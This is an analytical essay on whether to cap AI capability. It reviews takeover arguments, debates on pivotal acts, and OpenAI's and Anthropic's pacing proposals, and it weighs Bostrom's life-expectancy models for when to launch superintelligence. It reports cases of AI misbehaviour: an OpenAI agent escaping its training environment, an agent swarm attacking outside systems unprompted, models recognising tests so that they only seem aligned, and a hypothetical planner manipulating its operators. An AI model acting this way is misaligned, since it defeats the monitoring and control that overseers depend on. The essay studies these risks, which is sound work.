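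The first premise depends on a broad definition of a goal. Bensinger counts a system as having goals if it selects outputs that competently steer the world towards particular states. It may have several goals, they may change, and it doesn't need a model of itself. Whatever the goals are, it can usually achieve more of them if it keeps running and has more resources. People might switch it off, and they use resources it could put to other purposes. One commenter objected that an AI indifferent to people would still need them, because people run the power stations and chip factories that keep it working. That is a good reason to think a misaligned system would wait, perhaps for years, until it could replace them, but it doesn't give the system a lasting reason to keep people alive.

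Bensinger defends the second premise by distinguishing understanding human values from acting on them. A very capable AI with quite different goals would still have reason to learn what people value, because people are part of its environment. He thinks nobody could give the first STEM-level systems the full range of human values, and he doubts that developers could give them even the few that would make them safe to use for one ambitious task.

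Some commenters disputed the third premise, arguing that thinking alone doesn't produce new technology. Inventors have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and a clever AI would have to do the same. If they are right, AI is less dangerous but also less useful, because it would need the same slow experiments to find a cure. The capability AI needs to be dangerous and the capability it needs to be useful would both be higher, but the gap between them wouldn't necessarily be wider.

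The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Suppose each of the three defaults independently has an 80% chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which is too low to call very likely. At 95% each, it is about 86%. Bensinger anticipates this objection and says he could define a "strong default" as one strong enough to make the premise true. That fixes the logic, but accepting each of the first three premises then requires more confidence. Even 51% would be a terrible risk, so the case for a limit doesn't depend on a conclusion nearly as strong as Bensinger's.

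In his last footnote, Bensinger says he thinks the easiest pivotal acts are somewhat harder than the easiest ways for a misaligned AI to seize power, though he expects AI to become capable of both at about the same time. If he is right, a capability limit strict enough to prevent a takeover would also keep AI from performing pivotal acts.

### How more time lowers the useful level

A commenter asked Bensinger why human scientists can't perform a pivotal act themselves if they already count as STEM-level intelligences. Bensinger agreed that the weakest STEM-level AI couldn't perform one either, but said he expects developers to progress from that level to far more powerful systems within a few years. Many of the acts he has in mind rely on advanced nanotechnology. He thinks people could build it without AI, but that misaligned AI will probably destroy the world first.

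He also gave estimates from an unpublished draft that he and a MIRI colleague wrote in 2017. They estimated that fifty copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, working in five teams with plenty of support staff and no better AI than existed at the time, would have an even chance of developing nanotechnology roughly as capable as biology within 25 years. For a real organisation with $10 billion and a leader who could attract top researchers, they put the chance at 15% in 10 years and 40% in 25, rising to 85% with $20 billion and 50 years.

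These are rough, intuitive guesses, and whether such machines are feasible at all is a separate dispute. But they come from people who think AI strong enough to do this quickly would probably kill everyone, and they imply that much of the extra capability is needed to save time. Human scientists and money may be enough for a team that has fifty years, but finishing in two would take AI far more capable than human scientists.

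A weaker AI would shorten the wait without doing the hardest thinking. Suppose a project would take people 50 years, with 40 years of calculation and routine experiments and 10 years of work on the few ideas that make the rest possible. An AI that did the routine part ten times as fast, but couldn't help with the ideas, would cut the project to 14 years. That is too slow for someone who has to stop a rival by next spring, but it would be very good for a disease as old as humanity.

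So the argument about pivotal acts doesn't apply to medicine. A pivotal act has a deadline because others are racing to build dangerous AI, and an enforced capability limit would stop that race. Governments that could enforce one would achieve the purpose of the pivotal act, and could then use weaker AI and wait. If they can't enforce one, the deadline and Yudkowsky's dilemma remain.

Time can't replace every kind of ability, however. Bensinger expects that a million chimpanzees with billions of years would never build a superintelligence unless they evolved into something cleverer. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on Scientific Reasoning and Pivotal Acts* (2021), Ngo asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky said it might never get much past its present point. Ngo found it a surprising coincidence that humans would be only just clever enough. Yudkowsky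 thought this was to be expected, since if less intelligence had been enough, a less intelligent species would have developed science first. But even if he is right about the threshold, human scientists are already above it, so the AI they use can be below it as long as they do the work it can't.

The same reasoning makes a limit on depth alone look risky. If more time can make up for less ability, so can higher speed. Bensinger thinks a thousand emulations of top human researchers, running a thousand times as fast as people, could readily halt AI progress for as long as they liked. At that speed, 25 years of thinking takes about nine days. Experiments would not speed up, but AI no deeper than a good scientist could do decades of planning before anyone noticed.

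### Ngo's planner that only writes plans down

Ngo also suggested an AI that writes plans for people to read but never carries them out. Yudkowsky questioned why this would be safer. If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, he argued, it hardly matters whether the AI or a person emails the DNA sequence to a laboratory, because a person who follows the plan is acting for the AI. He granted that an AI that planned only for hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer, but said anyone could make it dangerous by describing the real situation to it as a hypothetical one.

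Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky said that 1% would be lethal if the system was designing nanomachines, and that for the system to be safe, it would have to think so little about killing its operators that it never finished the thought.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same proposal. In Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Shah argues that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't see where it leads. Having people carry out the AI's plans therefore raises the capability at which AI becomes dangerous, even if it doesn't solve the underlying problem. Shah thinks there is a reasonable chance that measures like this would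 be enough up to the capability a pivotal act requires. Yudkowsky replied that plans weak enough to have no inhumanly large consequences make the AI "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning that it changes nothing.

The protection a written plan gives depends on whether people can check it. Yudkowsky imagines megabytes of instructions for small manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place, and rightly says that no human could work out what all of them were for. A pill is much easier to check. Each molecule of its active ingredient may have fewer than a hundred atoms, chemists can make it by a route they understand, and other people test it on cells, animals and volunteers before anyone sells it. Any hidden purpose would have to go undetected through all of these steps. Some medical plans are harder to check, such as an engineered virus that carries genes into cells, but many useful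 drugs would fall in the gap Shah describes between a harmless rock and a lethal plan.

### Christiano's reply that weaker AI comes first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has debated Yudkowsky about the pace of AI progress, disagrees that the important research requires a dangerous system. He expects weaker AI to speed up research, including safety research, before any system can overpower humanity. He thinks that by the time such a system arrived, people would have better methods for controlling it, and much of the science it was supposed to deliver would already be done.

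This depends on capability rising gradually enough to leave time for the weaker systems to be useful. Shah expects it to. He thinks AI's shallow rules of thumb will become steadily less shallow until they amount to real planning, and suspects that Yudkowsky expects a sharper break. Ngo argued that there would probably be few sudden jumps, because people will always be filling in whatever AI can't yet do. Yudkowsky answered that complicated processes usually contain thresholds, and that they look smooth only to people who don't know the details. He guessed that the period of roughly human-level AI would last less than five years.

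He was blunter about safety research, telling Shah that AI that can do alignment research better than people is dangerous because of how powerful the work is, however the AI does it. This is convincing for an AI that solves the whole problem alone, but much less so for one that finds bugs, runs experiments and checks proofs for human researchers, who would still choose the approach and judge the results. Such help may not solve alignment in a few years, but Christiano's reply depends only on the help coming early and accumulating. The reply requires even less for medicine, because a treatment found with weak AI is useful whether or not anyone solves alignment.

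### What current models reveal about the premises

In 2021, Ngo predicted that AI would be able to do mathematics by shallow thinking, as it had done with Go. Yudkowsky also suspected that mathematics was shallower than science, but noted that AI had mastered Go and not mathematics. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but this does little to settle their disagreement because both expected mathematics to be easier for AI than science.

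Science is a better test. In 2021 Yudkowsky couldn't rule out that people would use such shallow systems to write correct scientific papers within five years, but he would have been surprised, and would have suspected that the system had learned something deep after all. Five years later, laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems. Either shallow thinking can achieve more than he expected, which leaves more room for a level of capability that is both safe and useful, or current models already think deeply enough to be close to dangerous. People can still switch these models off, so AI has done some original science without ending human control. But nobody has yet asked a model to do anything as hard as the engineering Yudkowsky had in mind.

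Changes in how developers train models have weakened Ngo's reasons for optimism. He was hopeful partly because language models had learned to reason by predicting text, and said he would be significantly less optimistic if developers had first had to train them on tasks in complex environments. Pretraining still comes first, but developers now add a great deal of training that rewards models for completing long tasks. Ngo had also imagined a scientific AI that lost track of what it was doing after a few days because nobody had trained it to keep going, but companies want agents that can work for longer and train them to do so.

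This bears on Bensinger's first premise, since current agents plainly steer towards outcomes. The OpenAI agent that got out of its closed training environment is some evidence that they can also treat a safeguard as an obstacle, but it doesn't show that they would seek power in general. The third premise is partly about how long AI stays near human level, which people can now begin to observe. The fifth is mainly about what researchers and governments do.

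Models provide the least evidence about the second premise. Most of them behave well most of the time, which looks like evidence against it. But Bensinger cites an argument by Soares that AI will score better and better on alignment tests before it reaches the dangerous level, giving people a false sense of security. That may be true, but it would mean that no amount of good behaviour by weaker systems could count against the premise, so its fit with the evidence so far gives doubters no reason to accept it.

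MIRI still holds the general view. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024, updated December 2025) says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. It argues that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones, and that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. That is a good reason not to expect AI to stop at a useful level by itself, but it doesn't show whether people could make it stop there. MIRI now says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

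## The case for a limit that rises as safeguards are proved

MIRI doubts that AI will stay for long at a level where it is both useful and safe. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also expect AI to keep improving, but they think people can slow it down, or hold it at chosen points until the safeguards are good enough. If they are right, developers can raise the limit after better safeguards make more capable AI safe, and each breakthrough becomes possible once the limit is high enough for it. Nobody has to find a single permanent level at which AI can cure diseases and people can still control it.

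### OpenAI's two principles

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed such a limit in their statement of 30 November 2026. One of their two principles would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The other principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to commit to the same.

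They suggest measuring progress mainly by how well a model predicts text. As Constantin reports, the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what models do. Suppose a company's monitoring catches 95 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage by its current model but only 60 of 100 by the next, because people can no longer follow much of the new model's reasoning. The company would have to hold the new model back until it had fixed this. The problem may be close. In September, in *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the poor monitorability of OpenAI's own Astra model alarming.

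Altman and Brockman give no number or date for the first limit. They also don't say who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that didn't. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they don't mention government involvement either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further in September. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would act alone to hold back further scaling if necessary, but that enforcing formal safety bars would take wider action, including international coordination.

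A limit that can rise still stops a developer who can't show that the safeguards work. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, commented that OpenAI's principles amount to no limits at all. That is too harsh on the idea of a rising limit, but fair to OpenAI's statement as published, because if each company judges its own safeguards, a company that wants to continue will usually find them sufficient.

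### Losing control of an AI that means well

Altman and Brockman argue that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Most other arguments for a limit start from the fear that AI will pursue the wrong things.

A health ministry might ask such an AI how to end a disease and receive ten thousand pages of biology that no scientist can follow. Even if the AI were honest and the plan were good, officials would have no way to tell a good reason for refusing it from a bad one, so they would approve this plan and then the next. After some years they would still have the formal power to say no, but the AI would be making the decisions without having seized control.

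A perfectly aligned AI might respect people's wish to stay in charge by explaining its plan or offering several to choose from, as Drexler suggested. This works well when the gap in understanding is small. A doctor can explain a treatment to a patient who knows no medicine, and the patient can ask another doctor. When the gap is enormous, the AI has to decide which of a million considerations to mention and how to simplify them, and even honest decisions about this can settle the outcome. A second AI could check the first, but people would not understand the second one either.

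Mateusz offered a capability limit as a fallback in case researchers fail to solve alignment. Altman and Brockman's argument implies that people would need a limit even if researchers succeeded, and that how high it was set would depend on how much people can understand. This matters less for medicine than it seems to, because doctors can test a pill in patients without following the reasoning that led to it. The argument is much stronger for plans that people must judge before anyone tries them, such as releasing an engineered organism into the wild.

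Wanting to stay in control for its own sake is a weaker reason to give up a cure than the risk of extinction. Some people would gladly let a perfectly aligned AI make decisions they don't understand if it cured their cancer. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They are right, because the answer depends on how much people value being in control for its own sake.

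### What Amodei would do with the time

Amodei has always asked what anyone would do with the extra time if AI development slowed down. He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense because models couldn't yet act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them how alignment fails and what prevents it.

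In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside systems without being asked to. Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The extra time would also let outside evaluators confirm the results and the public debate how to use the technology.

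This argument is convincing about alignment research but less so about government. Officials could have begun training inspectors and negotiating with China in 2023 without better models. But Amodei's reasoning implies that a month of delay is more useful when models are already strong, as long as they are not yet dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues for a short pause late in development.

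In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI doubts that the extra time would teach anyone enough. The researcher argues that models increasingly detect when people are watching them, so future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if people could not constrain them. Models will seem more and more aligned whether they are or not. If so, developers would learn little from spending an extra year watching how models behave. Amodei also wants developers to look inside models to see what they are doing, which might work even on a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. The objection is more serious for OpenAI's thresholds, because developers can't show that their safeguards are sufficient if they can't trust the tests.

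### The proposed law and Anthropic's own steps

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking the first step without waiting for anyone else.

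In the November essay, Amodei turned this into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. The government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

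The speed limit is the most original part. AI companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data, and Amodei sees nothing wrong with that. The other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, without any human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between the two, he proposes that a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

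The wait would apply only to research on making AI more capable. A biologist could use the new model to study lung scarring on the day it came out. Amodei's speed limit would therefore delay medicine only by delaying later models, so it would harm patients much less than a ban on any use of the strongest model.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short trial of this idea. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this delay was meant mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. According to Amodei, no security incident prompted it.

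He still rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would deprive people of great benefits. He also believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Limits on level and limits on rate

OpenAI's thresholds limit the level that AI reaches, while Amodei's wait limits how fast it gets there. Suppose AI stands at 50 on a scale of capability, gains 10 points a year, and becomes dangerous at 70 unless people develop better safeguards. Without a limit, they have two years to develop them. If a law halves the rate of progress, they have four years, and if it instead holds AI at 65, they have as long as they need.

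If the safeguards take three years, both laws work. If they take six, the limit on rate fails, because AI reaches 70 two years before the safeguards are ready. Whoever sets the rate has to guess in advance how long the safety work will take. A limit on level doesn't require that guess, but it does require a regulator to recognise when the work is finished. It can fail if the regulator wrongly decides in the third year that the safeguards are good enough and lets developers continue.

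The two limits also affect science differently. In this example, a breakthrough that needs AI at 60 would arrive after one year under the limit on level and after two under the limit on rate. A breakthrough that needs 68 would arrive after 3.6 years under the limit on rate, but under the limit on level it would have to wait until someone proved the safeguards, which might never happen.

Amodei's proposals combine limits on the rate of AI progress with limits on its level. If an agency kept extending the wait until it was satisfied with the safeguards, the wait would limit the level of AI that companies could use for AI research. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei also favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the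 computing power that companies use for AI research, because he thinks that, given the current state of risk assessment, decisions about blocking particular models will inevitably involve contested judgement calls. A cap would not require anyone to judge whether a model was safe, but it would limit only the rate of progress.

### Using AI to make AI safe

Limiting AI's capability is more useful if the AI people already have can help finish the safety work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, argues in *AI for AI safety* that it can. He describes two feedback loops. One is recursive self-improvement, which makes AI more capable. In the other, AI helps make AI safer, so that people can safely use stronger AI, which then does more of the safety work. Carlsmith wants people to use the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability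 loop.

Suppose people working without AI would need ten years to build dangerous AI and ten years to learn how to control it. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast but only doubles the speed of safety research, dangerous AI arrives after one year and the means to control it after five. Either someone has to hold capability back for the four years in between, or AI has to speed up safety research nearly tenfold too. If safety research gets no comparable speedup and nobody holds capability back much, Carlsmith expects disaster, at least if the safety problems are relatively hard.

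Carlsmith uses "safety work" to include alignment, measuring and forecasting how risky a new system is, and restraining capability. An AI might look for signs of deception in another model's reasoning, design tests that are harder to recognise as tests, or help inspectors check that a data centre is keeping to an agreement.

The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI can help a great deal with safety but can't yet take power from people. This is similar to Mateusz's Goldilocks zone, except that the AI does safety research instead of finding the cure. A limit that rises in steps could keep AI in this range of capability while it does that research.

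Yudkowsky's objection that AI able to solve alignment would itself be dangerous doesn't rule out such a range, because weaker AI could still help human researchers under supervision. But if people eventually let AI run the research alone, it would probably be strong enough to take over, so they would be relying on it to be well aligned. The supervised work has to go far enough to justify that trust.

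A commenter on *AI for AI safety* objected that an AI's safety depends on many things besides its capability. A company could therefore leave the sweet spot without building a stronger model, for example by giving the same model access to more computers or, to save money, no longer reading its reasoning. A rule meant to keep AI in the sweet spot would have to cover how companies use a model as well as how capable it is.

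### How much delay the waits would cause

Lifland estimated how much Amodei's waits would delay more capable AI. If companies applied a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement in their models from January 2027, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later. A wait of 14 days would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These delays are the middle values of wide ranges.

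It may seem odd that a 90-day wait, repeated for one model after another, delays the final result so little. The reason is that the company goes on doing research with its older model in the meantime. It loses only the extra speed the new one would have given it:

days lost per model = days of waiting × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The speed-up is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If the speed-up is 1.5, the company loses a third of each wait. With a 75-day wait, it loses 25 days per generation of models, or five months over six generations. If the wait is 14 days, it loses less than five days per generation, or 28 days over six.

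Häggström estimates that a 14-day wait over six generations would add 84 days, and he thinks even that is far too little. He assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that all progress stops during each wait. Without that assumption, the figure would be a third as large. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only sensible thing to do is stop.

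Lifland is more positive about the 14-day wait, which he calls non-negligible and good practice for longer waits. The delay is too short to be of much use in itself, but the practice could be valuable because it will show whether a company can keep its best model out of its own research when every team would like to use it. Even the longer wait in Amodei's proposed law would add only a few months, and Amodei wants a year or two. The agency would have to lengthen that wait a lot, or other parts of the law would have to provide most of the delay.

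The six-week delay to pretraining looks even smaller, since Lifland's model suggests that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei is considering what Anthropic gives up, while Lifland is estimating how much time the world gains. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic was giving up anything, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic could check this, though outsiders can't.

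### Whether a year or two is enough

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks that with the right choices, people can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, even if AI speeds up safety research, and he calls the companies' plans to use AI this way nebulous.

They are partly talking about different amounts of safety. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and two more years of research would halve it, that research would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei hopes, but the remaining 10% chance would not be very small.

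The length of the slowdown matters because of China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the American companies slowed down, even a year or two could erase their lead. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, with export controls on chips and better protection against theft, while seeking its cooperation on safety. Those measures might allow the extra year, but it is hard to see how they could allow ten.

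Lifland therefore wants an international deal. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume the research, but go as slowly as they could without losing.

Nobody knows how long alignment will take, which is a good reason to prefer OpenAI's thresholds to any fixed delay, since a threshold can hold for as long as the work takes. But if only American companies had to respect it, the pressure to lift it would grow as Chinese companies came closer to catching up. So if alignment turns out to be slow, OpenAI's proposal needs an international deal as much as Lifland's does.

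### Whether the companies want rules for their own benefit

Some critics think the proposals have little to do with safety. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He means that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion.

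EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's objection to a proposal to apply safety rules to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took twice that many. Anthropic could easily afford a $5 million audit, but the same audit could ruin a small company that trains a model of that size. This is a good argument for a higher threshold, but not against limiting the leading companies.

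Amodei's wait would be a poor way to protect the leading AI companies. It would apply only to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would mostly restrict those companies and give the rest time to catch up. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for one weak federal law that replaced state laws.

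OpenAI's thresholds are easier to abuse because someone has to decide what counts as a sufficient safeguard. If the largest companies write the tests, they may design ones that only they can afford to pass. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. That is a better response to the companies' mixed motives than having no rules.

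Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks has also asked why the companies need the government's permission to slow down. Häggström, who is far more afraid of AI than Sacks, asks much the same question. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Altman and Brockman reply that without shared rules, the more careful companies would fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei adds that some kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult without government support.

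Another of StanislavKrym's readers, Roger Dearnaley, put numbers on the case for carrying on. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. But every company that considers itself the most careful can reason this way, and then none of them stops. An enforced limit would remove this reason to carry on, because less careful rivals would have to stop too.

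## The case that delay costs more lives than it saves

While a limit was in force, people would go on dying of diseases that stronger AI might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age and illness. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs these deaths against the ones a misaligned AI might cause. It concludes that people alive today would plausibly live longer, on average, if developers built superintelligence reasonably soon, even if there were a high risk that it would kill everyone.

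Bostrom has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, and he still takes the danger seriously. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die within months. The operation might kill the patient at once, so the patient has to decide whether to have it now or wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play roulette is safe.

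The argument considers only the interests of people already alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and much of the criticism of his paper is about this choice.

### How a 97% risk could raise life expectancy

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it, because global life expectancy is about 73 and half the world's people are younger than about 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

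Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) ÷ (q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07%). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life afterwards were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%.

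The result depends heavily on radical life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 33% (1 − 40/60). That is still far more risk than most people would accept from a new technology.

It also depends on giving full weight to years of life centuries away. Economists often discount the future, and Bostrom tries a rate of 3% a year in a later model. Under his formula, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk falls to 44%, or 72% if life after the launch is twice as good. Someone who cares far more about the next few decades than about the year 3000 should therefore be much more cautious than the famous figure suggests.

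### How long to wait for safer AI

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, since developers could launch later, after more work on safety. In Bostrom's timing model, the probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks steadily:

P(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt)

where t is the number of years until launch and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The number of years an average person can expect to live is then

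E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − P(t)) ÷ m₁

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The launch date that makes E(t) largest is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

and if this is negative, the best time is now. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, and the last column follows from the same formula.

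| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Stop waiting once risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

These reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 50% risk to 45% in the first year. Long waits occur only when the risk starts high and safety work proceeds at a moderate speed, because very fast work is soon finished and people gain little by waiting for very slow work. The top row is the most alarming because it means launching at a 50% risk of killing everyone, on the grounds that waiting a year would only lower the risk to 49.5%.

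Bostrom then adds considerations that lengthen or shorten the wait. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens it to 11.3 years, because the long life after a launch is worth less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people have more reason to hurry, and the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Adding people's reluctance to gamble with their lives raises it to 8.4. The changes are larger when safety work is slow, but in this case the wait stays at roughly a decade.

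### Reaching the capability fast and pausing before deployment

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have a system they could deploy as superintelligence, because before then researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns.

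In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five, and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% falls to about 14% after the first stage and about 10% after the second. For a starting risk of either 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, the length of the first two stages. If the risk starts at 80%, the best pause lasts through the third stage, for a total of 6.3 years.

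If the fast progress comes only after the system is ready, there is a case for making it ready sooner. Suppose developers would normally need five years, during which the risk would fall from 20% by 5% a year. If they could skip those years, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before the system would normally have been ready. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 95%, however, the best choice is to use all five years and then pause for another five.

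A fixed pause is also worse than one that responds to evidence. Bostrom models a series of safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In his model, the best policy is to launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Testing can make the average wait longer or shorter, depending on the scenario. The model gives some support to OpenAI's thresholds, which also depend on results instead of dates, but Bostrom doubts that regulators could write the criteria precisely enough.

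Bostrom's advice conflicts with a capability limit, which would keep developers from building the dangerous system until they had better safeguards. He would have them build it quickly and then delay its release. In his model, all the danger comes at launch, so the system does no harm while researchers study it. That assumption is weak, because OpenAI's agent escaped during training. If a system can escape before anyone deploys it, part of the risk comes at the start of the pause, and later testing cannot remove it.

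Bostrom also assumes a burst of safety progress. Amodei would probably share that assumption, but if models can recognise tests, the burst will be smaller than Bostrom hopes, and there will be less reason to hurry towards the finished system.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. Work might move to less careful countries, or into military projects exempted on national security grounds. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. Governments might also build a system of control to enforce the pause and then use it for other purposes.

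He especially worries that a temporary pause would become permanent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have taken over.

For these reasons, his preferred option is a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. It needs no regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he admits that leads are now only a few months long, which is shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his own model. He also sees some promise in a short-term agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

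A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that most items on the list describe pauses that fail, and that a successful pause would also cover chips and algorithms. This is a good answer to the worry that work would move elsewhere, but not to the worry that a pause could become permanent, because only a well-enforced pause could last forever.

### What medicine from limited AI would change

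The models so far assume that people keep dying at today's rate until the launch, but AI below a capability limit might lower that rate. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut mortality quickly, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people worldwide. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time is more likely to be an increase, for example if weaker AI helps someone make a biological weapon.

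But he grants that an effective anti-ageing therapy could justify a much longer wait, whether it came from limited AI or from scientists working without AI. If people became confident that such a therapy would cut mortality from ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, when the risk would be much lower. If nearly all deaths were due to ageing, each of the first five years would have as many deaths as usual, and each of the other 45 would have a tenth as many. The total would equal 9.5 years of deaths at today's rate (5 + 4.5).

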